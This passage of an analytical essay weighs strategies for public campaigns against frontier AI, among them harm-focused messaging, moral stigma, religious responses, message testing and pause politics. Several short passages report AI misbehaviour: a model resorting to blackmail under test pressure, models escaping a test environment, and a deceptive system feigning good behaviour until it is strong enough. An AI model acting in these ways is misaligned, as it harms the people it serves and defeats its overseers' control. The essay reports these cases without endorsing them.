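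Sweden fits the account less well. Swedes trust their institutions unusually strongly, yet the Swedish think tank Futurion (2026) found them more negative about AI's effects than people in the Seismic Foundation's five countries had been a year earlier. Views may have become more negative everywhere in that year, but general distrust is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Grievance can also discourage action. The American philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2025) noticed a "sense of defeatism" when people talked about the power of technology companies, because they saw no system that would keep those companies in check.

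To find people who might act, the Seismic Foundation asked its respondents to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposed statements for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). It reduced the answers to a smaller set of independent scales and used a statistical model to sort people into 20 clusters. It then picked five whose members worried about AI, or thought it threatened their jobs, and were also more inclined than average to take civic action. It called these groups Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers.

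Trippenbach and colleagues concentrate on two of the five groups. The Tech-Positive Urbanites, about 20 million people across the five countries, are well educated, politically active and keen users of AI. They are twice as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their jobs. The Globalist Guardians, whom Trippenbach and colleagues call World Guardians, number about 31 million. They are older and more affluent, vote and sign petitions, and worry more about future generations and AI in warfare than about their own work.

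The people most ready to campaign against AI seem to be fairly comfortable, although grievance may help to explain who dislikes it. The clusters also provide little evidence about which message would motivate these campaigners, because the analysts sorted people by attitudes and habits, not by how they responded to an appeal. The Guardians' concerns are fairly similar to those of the plain-warning camp.

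Sander Volten, the foundation's founder, predicted in July 2025 that "one spark", such as a round of layoffs or a scandal, could inflame opinion in these groups. The coverage of Adam Raine's death came the next month, but general concern in the United States, as measured by Pew Research Center, hardly changed between June 2025 and June 2026. However, a survey of the whole population would miss a surge of activism in a small group.

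### Whether concern carries over to frontier AI

Even if all of this is true, the strategy could still fail, because it assumes that concern about everyday harms will lead to support for limits on frontier AI, or at least to laws that impose them. People's views might broaden. A mother who learns that a company cannot make a chatbot reliably safe for her son might start to wonder what else it cannot control. Or the law might expand even if her views stay the same, because an agency that audits chatbots on parents' behalf could also test a new model's hacking skill.

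There is little evidence that views widen in this way. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to use both messages, although *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the experiments leave open whether such stories distract regulators and funders. But the everyday-harms strategy needs concern about present harms, such as those from chatbots, to increase concern about catastrophe.

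Whether the law widens to cover dangerous AI development depends on the rule. Pre-release safety tests apply only when a company is ready to release a model, which would have been too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. Auditors could catch that kind of danger if the law gave them access during development. Liability for injuries to teenagers would give a company little reason to train smaller models, and no rule on Trippenbach and colleagues' list caps training.

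Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the campaign could stall. Legislators could satisfy angry parents with age limits, content warnings or parental controls, and leave regulators no better able to deal with a dangerous model. They reply that campaigners must present each harm as a sign of a wider failure and keep pushing after the first law passes. That would be hard, because campaigners would have to tell parents who had just won a new law that it was not enough.

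The technology founder would have the public make AI impossible to ignore and experts turn that pressure into workable rules, so parents would not need to understand frontier AI. But if the experts used the pressure to ask for a limit on training, industry lobbyists could truthfully say that the parents had never asked for one. A commenter on *The dial of progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected more broadly that mass movements are "hard-to-aim". The reply was that a movement against AI may arise anyway, and will be worse if people who understand the danger stay out of it.

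### Sincerity, and the reply to the barriers

Choosing a message for its appeal can also look insincere. A campaigner who worries most about extinction but talks to parents about chatbots because a survey favoured that topic has a motive he is not sharing. Some of the language makes this worse. After mentioning the suicides of minors, Trippenbach and colleagues call the public "ripe" for engagement, and Volten spoke of finding places where opinion was "tinder-dry". A bereaved parent could reasonably feel used. Soares's warning about losing listeners' trust applies here too.

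The best reply is that the everyday harms are real and that campaigners can be open about their concern with catastrophic risk. The founder says plainly that catastrophic risk matters but that extinction is the wrong place to begin. Other people lead with present harms because they think those are the ones that matter. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that AI executives talk about wiping out civilisation to draw attention away from current harm. People who hold that view are clearly not hiding a fear of extinction, but they would make poor allies when the campaign moved from children to superintelligence.

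Campaigners who favour plain warnings reply that most people have never come up against the three barriers. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026), who originated ControlAI's plan for approaching institutions, agrees with Miotti that most people have simply not heard of the danger, and thinks other organisations have mistaken this for a failure of persuasion. But Trippenbach and colleagues point to three years of prominent coverage. The search figures fit both accounts, because neither people who have never heard of the danger nor people who have pushed it out of mind will look it up.

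Both sides have more trouble explaining the third of Americans who already see a high risk of extinction. The danger may still seem too remote from their own lives, as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect. But if they feel as powerless as Theusch does, a story about a chatbot would not help either unless it came with something they could do.

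## The case for treating AI development as morally wrong

People can fear AI without thinking that those who build it are doing wrong. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argued in 2023 that moral condemnation could do more than any regulation to slow artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person. If enough people came to see work on AGI as evil, he reasoned, developers would run short of staff, money and political protection, and AGI would be much less likely to arrive by 2043. He first presented this backlash as a forecast, but has since argued that campaigners should try to bring it about.

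### How stigma would slow the work

Miller expected the condemnation to start with existing products. Professionals who lost their jobs to AI would have the time and skill to organise. Sexual chatbots would offend both religious conservatives and feminists, and eventually someone would use AI to commit a massacre. Moral disgust spreads by contact, so each scandal would also taint uninvolved companies and researchers.

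Recruitment would suffer first. AI researchers are used to admiration, which Miller thinks makes them easy to shame. People who study the genetics of intelligence, by contrast, have had decades to get used to hostility. An AI engineer can also move to cybersecurity or computer games and still earn a good living. Much of the pressure would come from friends and family. Miller imagines parents disowning children who work in AI, and landlords refusing to rent to them.

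Investors would follow, because funds that screen companies on ethical grounds would exclude AI developers. If a large company owned an AI laboratory, its share price would fall. Banks, law firms and chip suppliers might turn developers away. Politicians could then pass bans that had once looked impossible, and prosecutors could use existing laws against reckless endangerment.

Miller sees little hope for a ban without this groundwork. Enforcing a ban ultimately requires police officers or soldiers to use force against developers who have strong reasons to disobey, and he thinks officers and soldiers will do that only for a rule they believe is righteous. People who considered the work evil would also report it, so the state would not have to watch every computer. That is one answer to the Bloomington mayor's worry about privacy, though residents may be no more comfortable with being watched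 by their neighbours.

Some of this has happened on a small scale. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense, and Google let it lapse. This supports Miller's claim that AI companies need their engineers' goodwill. But other contractors continued the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons.

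The argument about investors is weaker. Miller points out that many of them already avoid alcohol, tobacco and gambling, but all three industries still make plenty of money. *The Price of Sin* (2009), by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, found that institutions such as pension funds held less stock in these industries than in comparable ones, and that the shares earned higher returns. Avoidance probably made the shares cheaper, and investors without those objections then bought them. Avoidance might hurt a frontier AI developer more than a brewer, because the developer has to raise enormous sums before its products pay for themselves. Even so, a modest rise in the cost of capital would be much less damaging than the collapse Miller describes.

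### Slavery, poison gas and landmines

Miller believes that stigma was central to almost every successful moral reform, including the campaigns against slavery and for women's rights. His closest comparisons are with weapons. He argues that the horror of gas attacks in the First World War made it fairly easy to agree on international bans on chemical weapons, and that a later campaign stigmatised landmines.

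The weapons bans were slower and narrower than this suggests. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but let countries go on developing and stockpiling them, and a treaty banning that too did not open for signature until 1993. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty against landmines, and in 2025 several of Russia's European neighbours decided to leave it because they feared an invasion. Governments that believe they are in an AI race could find similar reasons to make an exception. Campaigners in all these cases could also point to people whom the practice had already maimed, killed or enslaved.

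Human cloning, another of Miller's examples, is a better comparison because people condemned it before anyone had done it. One critic of his essay replied that cloning promised uncertain gains and required rare skills, whereas computing power is useful almost everywhere. That is a good objection to stigmatising AI as a whole, but a weaker one to stigmatising frontier training, which requires huge data centres that only a few companies can afford.

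Another critic thought condemnation would backfire if it came too early, and used vegetarianism as an example. In parts of India where most people are vegetarian, disapproval seems to deter meat-eating. Where only one person in a hundred is vegetarian, calling the other 99 evil forces bystanders to decide which side is wrong, and most will decide against the vegetarian. The public also relies on experts to tell it whether the danger from AI is real, and many of those experts work at AI companies, so campaigners who ostracise them may lose the people best able to confirm the danger.

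Miller answered with the common-knowledge argument that most people are already worried about AI and only need to discover that they are the majority. But the polls he has in mind measure worry, and someone can be very worried about AI without wanting to shun the people who build it.

### What religious leaders have condemned

Miller predicted that clergy would join in, and even that some would turn AI researchers away. The Catholic Church has been much friendlier. On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, a formal letter of teaching, at an event attended by Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Olah said that AI could displace human labour on a very large scale and asked religious communities to help push its development in a better direction, according to The Nation Thailand's *Pope Leo XIV calls for AI to be 'disarmed' in first encyclical* (2026).

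In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo wrote that it is "not permissible" to entrust lethal or irreversible decisions to artificial systems, and that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable. He also condemned employers who systematically sacrifice jobs for profit. These are judgments about how people use AI. His call for AI to be "disarmed" is narrower than it sounds. He meant freeing it from systems that make it an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death", and he compared this with the Church's support for nuclear disarmament.

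Leo was more cautious about development itself. According to Gondola's *XIV. Leó pápa a mesterséges intelligenciáról*, he wrote that technology is not evil in itself but is not neutral either, because it takes on the character of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it. He called for legal limits and independent oversight. Today's Catholic's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) quotes him as saying that "a slower pace in adopting AI does not mean opposing progress", and that politics must be capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Semafor's *Pope calls for 'disarming' of AI in first encyclical* (2026) reports that the New York Times concluded Leo was trying to shape AI's future more than to undermine it. Catholics who want a pause could quote him with some justification, but a Catholic engineer at Anthropic could also read the letter and continue working in good conscience.

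Leo also apologized for how long the Church took to condemn slavery. That delay complicates Miller's favourite precedent, since it shows that a great moral institution can tolerate an evil for centuries.

Some American evangelicals have distinguished more clearly between acceptable and unacceptable AI development. In May 2025 the pastors Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore wrote to President Trump in support of AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but against autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. They object to building such machines while nobody can control them, which is closer to what campaigners against superintelligence want than anything in Leo's letter.

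### How many people already object on moral grounds

Psychologists use the term moralisation for the process of a preference becoming a conviction about right and wrong. The most direct study of it for AI is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Yoel Inbar, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues. They first measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained about as much of it as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified food, and the amount jumped after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Because headlines reflect what editors think will attract readers, the researchers also surveyed representative samples of Americans.

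Most respondents did not oppose the particular uses of AI they were asked about, which included art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44% depending on the use, and the remaining respondents accepted it or had no firm view. Introducing a later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Inzlicht stressed that the moralisers are a minority, however loud.

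The researchers then tested the opponents for consequence insensitivity, and most said they would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. Most also thought that a small amount of AI was as wrong as a large amount, and that it was wrong everywhere, regardless of local customs. In an earlier version of the paper, opponents mostly disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but apparently not for chatbots, which are the closest of the four uses to the general-purpose systems that frontier companies build.

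These answers may overstate how absolute people are. A respondent who is told to imagine that AI is safe may not believe it, and may keep answering about the AI she knows. Edward Royzman and colleagues made this criticism of similar research in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2020), and argued that many supposed absolutists were really worried about consequences. The AI opponents also tended to explain themselves in practical terms. The researchers who surveyed them take this as a sign that people feel first and find reasons later, in line with Haidt's account, but people with practical worries would give the same explanations.

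Evidence from behaviour is harder to dismiss. The researchers invited some respondents back 75 or 573 days after the survey and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Respondents who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation of AI, roughly the gap between an average person and someone at the 84th percentile, used AI 42% less. This does not prove that moral conviction caused the refusal, since people who dislike computers for other reasons might both moralise AI more and use it less. But the attitude is more than a passing mood, because it predicted behaviour more than a year and a half later.

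### One general attitude, or many judgments

A single factor best explained the answers in the study. People who moralised AI art also tended to moralise legal AI, as if they had one attitude to AI in general and applied it to each case. Miller's theory of moral contagion would predict this pattern. The pattern is also a problem for a campaign against frontier AI, because people with this attitude may object as strongly to a drawing program as to a system that hacks computers.

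Another study seems to contradict this. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026), 589 Americans each rated the acceptability of 12 out of 100 ways of using and treating AI. Average ratings ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability) accounted for 91.4% of the variation in acceptability between uses. Respondents clearly distinguished between uses of AI, partly by their consequences.

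One finding is about differences between uses of AI, and the other is about differences between people. Suppose Anna rates AI art 3 out of 7 and AI judges 1, while Ben rates them 7 and 5. Both think AI judges are worse, so the uses differ in a predictable way. Anna is also harsher than Ben about everything, which is the sort of pattern that produces a single factor. Eriksson and colleagues found that differences between uses explained 36.7% of the variation in individual judgments. Much of the rest could come from differences between people like Anna and Ben, although it also includes chance and personal quirks.

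This is fairly encouraging for campaigners. A person who is hostile to AI in general can still be persuaded that some of it is much worse than the rest, especially if it is risky and leaves nobody accountable. But people in the study with more experience of AI found it more acceptable. If using AI softened their views, stigma may get harder to create as AI becomes part of daily life.

Neither study asked whether it is wrong to train a more capable system. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) did ask about development, and 63% of Americans surveyed in 2023 supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. But people can support a ban for practical reasons, just as they can support a speed limit without thinking fast drivers are immoral. Research on weapons has come closer to asking the moral question. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which covers nine countries,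 measures principled opposition by asking whether people agree, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It cautions that objections that depend on results need separate questions that vary how well the weapons perform. A similar survey could ask people whether they would still oppose superintelligence if its makers had shown that they could control it.

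### What conviction would do for a campaign

Moral conviction would help campaigns on AI turn opinion into action, which is where they are weakest. In *Moral Conviction and Political Engagement* (2008), Linda Skitka and Christopher Bauman found that Americans with stronger moral convictions about the presidential candidates were more likely to vote, even after accounting for how strongly they identified with a party. The effect held on the left and the right. People with moral convictions are also harder to reassure. This matters because the companies that campaigners want to restrain are the main source of information about whether their systems are safe, and could otherwise use favourable safety reports to placate the public.

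The firmness of this view has drawbacks, however. Someone who thinks building superintelligence is wrong in principle would not accept the Statement on Superintelligence's conditions for lifting a ban, or give a company credit for spending heavily on safety. They might also reject useful half-measures. The political scientist Timothy Ryan found in *No Compromise* (2017) that people who hold an issue as a moral conviction are more opposed to compromise on it and more inclined to punish politicians who compromise. Most frontier AI rules that a legislature could plausibly pass would be compromises.

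Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues see the same stubbornness as an obstacle to adoption, and write that society may have to address moral concerns to reap AI's benefits. Inzlicht, introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), calls AI "normal technology". A campaigner who thinks AI could kill everyone will not share that view, but can use the same data.

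A moral appeal can take consequences into account. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which a bereaved mother founded in California in 1980, helped make drink-driving shameful without stigmatising driving itself. Drink-driving was wrong because it exposed other people to a serious risk they had not agreed to, and the law could define the offence with a blood-alcohol limit. Campaigners could condemn reckless training runs on the same grounds. They would then be criticising frontier development rather than ordinary AI products, and could soften their criticism if the risk fell. However, there is no equivalent of a breathalyser test for AI. A fatal crash also provides evidence against the driver, whereas a company can insist after every training run that nothing went wrong.

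### Arguing from the listener's own values

People also differ in what they consider wrong, so campaigners have to decide whose morality to argue from. Moral reframing means defending a position with the listener's values instead of the speaker's. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested it in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). Some participants read about the harm people do to nature, while others read about pollution as contamination and saw photographs, including one of a person drinking dirty water. Liberals were much more pro-environment than conservatives in the first group, but the gap largely disappeared in the second.

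In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), the pair reported similar results on other subjects. Conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans. Liberals became more supportive of military spending after reading that the armed forces help poor people overcome inequality.

The idea has held up reasonably well in later tests. Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer (2023) ran two experiments with 4,138 Americans and found that a candidate with left-wing economic policies gained support by talking about patriotism, family and tradition. But these experiments applied the idea to a new subject rather than exactly repeating the early studies, and one of the technique's inventors helped run them. Such experiments also usually measure opinions right after people read a message, before any opponent can answer it.

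A conservative moral argument against superintelligence might be that it usurps a place that belongs to God or to humanity. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's survey result on crossing boundaries suggests that many would listen. A liberal argument might be that a few rich companies are gambling with everyone else's lives. Either could fail with people who have no moral view of AI yet. Andrew Luttrell, Aviva Philipp-Muller and Richard Petty found in *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (2019) that moral arguments were more persuasive than practical ones for people whose existing attitude had a moral basis, but less persuasive for everyone else. Most Americans in the moralisation study did not oppose the uses of AI it covered, so a practical argument may be the better choice for much of the public.

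Reframing can also be dishonest. An atheist who warns a church audience about playing God is using a reason he does not believe. In *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to groups that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. Campaigners can avoid the problem by letting pastors speak to churches and union officials speak to workers, each in their own words.

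### Hostility and violence

In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry insiders who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Lehane's job includes defending OpenAI against the people he blamed, and his accusation does not establish what the attacker believed or had read. Connecting the attack to extinction warnings, rather than to anger about jobs, a private grievance or mental illness, would require evidence from the attacker's own statements or from a court.

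There are still general reasons to worry. In *Moralization in Social Networks and the Emergence of Violence During Protests* (2018), Marlon Mooijman and colleagues studied the 2015 Baltimore protests that followed the death of a Black man in police custody. Hours with more moral language on Twitter tended to precede hours with more arrests. In their experiments, people found violence at a protest more acceptable when they saw the issue as moral and believed that others shared their view. Miller wants to spread both beliefs. Very few people who hold them will ever hurt anyone, but a movement with millions of supporters could contain a handful who would.

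Miller rejected violence in his original essay because he thought it nearly always damages the cause. PauseAI requires its protests to be peaceful. In November 2025, Stop AI, a smaller group that blockades company offices, announced that it had expelled a member who, it said, had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence. It also said it had told the police it feared for the safety of AI developers. Stop AI acted responsibly, but it was able to do so because it knew the man, and a campaign can't expel a stranger who has only watched its videos.

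One of Miller's critics suggested blaming chief executives and sparing ordinary researchers, much as the suffragette Constance Lytton wrote kindly of the policemen and prison guards who opposed her movement. This would make it easier for researchers to change sides, but it would also concentrate the public's anger on a few famous people, including Altman, whose addresses are known.

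## The case against relying on public appeals

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction, children or wrongdoing, but they all assume that the public is worth persuading. Their critics object that public appeals mislead people, backfire in politics, or make little difference. Some of these critics think AI is mostly safe, while others fear it as much as Yudkowsky does.

### Manipulation and exaggerated danger

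Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in AI start-ups, thinks the danger is overblown and that campaigners try different arguments until they find ones that persuade people. His 2026 letter *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public* describes a British study that tested alarming messages about AI. As Ng reads it, warnings of extinction largely failed, messages about warfare and the environment did better, and messages about jobs and children moved people to act, so he expects a flood of messages on those subjects. Ng takes the subjects seriously, but he thinks one-sided accounts of them lead to bad rules. He says data centres are very efficient for the work they do, so blocking them would hurt the environment. He also says some companies blame AI for layoffs when they had hired too many people during the pandemic.

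Ng cites nuclear power as a warning. He says that oil companies spent years stoking fear of it, and that the dirtier fuels people burned instead caused millions of early deaths. He gives no evidence that oil companies were the main reason nuclear power wasn't used more, and reactor accidents and construction costs surely mattered too. But whoever spread the fear, his point that people can also die for lack of a useful technology still holds.

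Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has criticised the testing of campaign messages about AI. According to Ben's Bites' summary of her criticism, two campaign groups tested phrases on people of different ages, genders and parties, and found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley accept that algorithms can pose real threats, but object to rhetoric that frightens legislators into stringent rules and crowds out calmer discussion.

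Testing messages is ordinary practice. Health agencies test anti-smoking advertisements, and a campaigner with three true reasons for a law has to lead with one of them. Using different words for different audiences isn't deceptive either, as long as the claims are compatible. A Republican who had heard about "dangerous AI" and a Democrat who had heard about "superintelligent AI" could discuss what they were told without either feeling misled.

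An appeal becomes deceptive when a speaker says something she believes is false, or hides something she knows would change the listener's mind. Suppose a group thinks data centres use little water but campaigns on water because it polls well. Every figure in its leaflets could be accurate and the leaflets would still mislead. A rough test is whether the appeal would still persuade people if they learned how the group chose it and what the group most wanted. Ng similarly asks whether a group holds a consistent position or promotes whatever will sway the public at the time.

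Some message testers are open about their aims. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding page for one such project, says the project will compare harms such as job losses, warfare and surveillance by how far they move people to sign a petition or join a campaign. Weiss-Blatt has a stronger case against the documentary *The AI Doc*, in which Ladish says an Anthropic model learned to blackmail on its own. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) replies that Anthropic's researchers put the model under heavy pressure and went through hundreds of prompts before it resorted to blackmail. If she is right, the film misled its viewers about the evidence, whether or not anyone had tested the claim on an audience first.

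The best reply to the wider charge is that campaigners' choice of words is not evidence of how AI will behave. Ng suspects some AI companies of encouraging fear to win favourable regulation or to advertise the power of their products. That explanation doesn't fit some insiders well. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about extinction in September 2026, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. He may be wrong, but his statements seem unlikely to have been meant as advertising.

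The critics also have to explain how these warnings can be both manipulative and ineffective. Ng says that his side beat back the extinction argument, and Weiss-Blatt says in a post quoted on Reletter's *AI PANIC* page that years of such warnings failed to resonate with the public. If so, the warnings did not manipulate the public much, although they may have manipulated some legislators.

### Why calling for a pause may be bad politics

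Other critics share campaigners' fear of AI but object to their demand for a pause. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, compares these campaigners with people who oppose new housing in England. The most effective housing opponents call themselves the Campaign to Protect Rural England, not Pause Housebuilding, and in the 1940s they helped shape a planning system that allows new houses only when they are in the public interest. Clare suggests a similar system for AI, in which companies would have to pass independent audits, publish risk analyses, assess the effects on the economy and the environment, and compensate people whose livelihoods they disrupted. If no company could meet these conditions for a while, development would stop without anyone having demanded a pause.

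In a reply to Eevee (2024), *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, Marcus Abramovitch argues that a pause only slows AI down. Nearly all regulation does that, he says, and most of it also does something else useful, such as registering chips or testing models for dangerous abilities.

Clare's approach raises its own question about candour, because he describes rules that "ostensibly" aim to prevent harm. A company could fairly ask whether any evidence would satisfy the people who wrote them. He answers that most people who worry about AI also want its benefits, and would let a company go ahead once it had proved its system safe. That is a good defence of those people, but not of a campaigner who wanted to stop AI on any terms and used safety reviews as a cover.

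Replies to *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* on the Effective Altruism Forum challenged its comparison with housing. They argued that housing has little to do with rivalry between states, and that builders are far less powerful than AI companies. They also noted that campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified crops openly opposed the technology. One commenter argued that if nobody can yet prove an advanced system safe, Clare is already asking for a pause. If he is asking for less, the public may wrongly conclude that someone has dealt with the danger.

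Another commenter posted survey estimates that qualify Clare's claim. About 70% of the public wanted an AI regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, and 21% did not. A pause on AI research was supported by 51% and opposed by 25%. Regulation was more popular, as Clare would expect, but about twice as many people supported a pause as opposed it.

Several commenters wanted demands for both a halt and strict regulation, because a group that calls for a halt can make strict regulation look moderate. Scholars of social movements call this a radical flank effect. One commenter cited Extinction Rebellion, which demanded net-zero British emissions by 2025, and thought it had helped bring the 2050 target into the mainstream. The timing weakens that example, since ministers asked their climate advisers about a net-zero date in October 2018, before the group had held a large protest.

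Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argues that AI campaigners cannot expect this kind of help. He was writing a week after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres. The Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed some sympathy, but Leicht thinks an alliance of the populist left and right repels the moderates a bill needs to reach 60 votes in the Senate. He reports that moderate Democrats rejected the premise within hours, using labels such as "idiocy" and "China First". Condemning a pause could become an easy way for politicians to show they are not against growth. Leicht also expects that a moderate who borrowed from the campaign would take up the popular worry about jobs and drop the worry about catastrophe.

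Leicht is just as worried about what the alliance would produce if it won. People who care about jobs, the environment or concentrated wealth have bigger lobbies than people who care about catastrophe. He predicts that in the final bargaining, safety campaigners might get obstacles to releasing AI products but no limits on companies' internal development, which includes the most dangerous work.

Party politics could also undo a victory. *We're Not Ready*, another forum post, tentatively judges that a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next party in power would probably overturn, was patchily enforced, and had no effect on chips or algorithms. A neutral message may not prevent a partisan split, either. One person who replied to Clare pointed out that American audiences hear "injustice" as left-wing and may even hear talk of children as conservative.

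Later events partly answer Leicht's argument. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune. The signatories look like the moderates Leicht could not find, because they share the concern about speed but ask for something milder than a halt. But they are not senators, and the escape probably did more to prompt their letter than any campaign for a pause.

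### Why each citizen may leave it to others

A campaign with an honest message and a popular demand could still attract few active supporters. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a policy would benefit a large group, each member gets the benefit whether or not she helped to win it, so each is tempted to let others do the work. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake can organise much more easily.

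Suppose, with invented figures, that a limit on dangerous training would be worth $100 to each of 100 million citizens and would cost each of five companies $1 billion. The citizens would gain $10 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the limit is worth having. But a day of campaigning that costs a citizen $50 might raise the chance of success by one in a million. Her own expected gain is a hundredth of a cent, so she stays at home. A company has good reason to lobby against the limit, because spending $10 million to lower the chance by five percentage points saves it an expected $50 million.

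Self-interest may still give the citizen too little reason to campaign when the danger is extinction, even though her own life is at stake. Say she values her life at $10 million and the limit would cut her risk of death by ten percentage points. Her day of campaigning is then worth $1 to her, still far less than it costs. If she has two children and values their lives as much as her own, the day is worth $3. But if she also values the life of each of 300 million other people at just $10, the day is worth about $300 more, and she should go. On these figures, a family-welfare appeal is not enough by itself, even if it makes her think of her children, but a civic appeal can be enough if it makes her care a little about a great many strangers.

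Olson's argument matters most when few voters are watching. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to Americans, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* replies, "Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones." Once enough voters care about an issue, a legislator who sides with the companies may lose her seat.

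That reply explains why campaigners want attention, but not why any one person would help them get it. Olson's answer was that groups survive by offering rewards only to those who take part. For a volunteer, these might include friendship, status or pride in doing their duty. Millions of people also vote even though a single vote almost never decides anything, so a strict calculation of personal gain doesn't fully explain why people take part. A few donors can also pay professional campaigners, such as ControlAI's staff, though that partly replaces the public instead of rallying it.

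Leicht argues that if only the United States paused, chips, money and talent would eventually gather elsewhere, possibly in a country where voters had less influence. A treaty would need almost every country to join, because a single country that refused could attract the investment. He doubts that Washington has enough goodwill among its allies or leverage over China to bring them all in quickly. Politicians facing an election would probably pass the domestic pause first and put off the treaty. American voters can punish their own senators for that delay, but they have no electoral influence over China's government.

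The best reply starts from the fact, which Leicht himself stresses, that frontier AI depends on an extremely complex supply chain mostly controlled by democracies. A pause in the countries that make the chips and build the largest systems could hold back their rivals for some time, though not for ever. The delay would be useful only if governments used it to negotiate. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in many other countries also put safety ahead of innovation, though their evidence from China was weaker.

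### Waiting for an accident

The last objection is that people respond to disasters, not to warnings about them. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne develop the idea in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper on how humanity might survive AI over thousands of years. One way is a worldwide ban on systems powerful enough to destroy humanity. The obstacles are that people disagree about the danger, developers have strong incentives to continue, and a country that stops alone may fall behind. The philosophers therefore recommend using accidents, when they happen, to win a ban.

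An accident could convince people who had dismissed the danger. It could also give rival governments something obvious to agree on, such as banning the ability that caused the accident. Near-accidents might have the same effects. But the AI would have to be clearly responsible, and the accident would have to be hard to prevent by adjusting the system. Otherwise, people would blame human error and continue as before.

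Larger accidents are less likely to happen but more likely to produce a ban. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a minor accident has a 50% chance of happening and a 1% chance of producing a ban if it does. For a serious accident the chances are 10% and 30%, and for an enormous one they are 1% and 90%. The serious accident then contributes most to the overall chance of a ban, 3%, against 0.5% for the minor one and 0.9% for the enormous one. A campaigner might therefore put most of her hopes in a medium-sized disaster, which is an uncomfortable thing to hope for.

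In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred object to the proposal because they doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come. People who profit from AI could describe a small accident as a fixable technical glitch, while a near-extinction could come too late for a ban to help. A useful accident may also never happen, because a deceptive system could behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, which Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

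Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use mass unemployment. If AI destroyed jobs quickly, they argue, unions in many countries could unite behind a ban on frontier research, and companies would find it hard to pass off millions of lost jobs as a glitch. The losses would have to be fast, because workers who lose their jobs gradually tend to blame themselves. So campaigners might have to support faster automation in the short run and oppose policies that soften its effects. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is ethically dubious and could make authoritarian government or war more likely. They also admit that the plan might defeat itself if workers found out about it, which means it clearly fails the test for deception.

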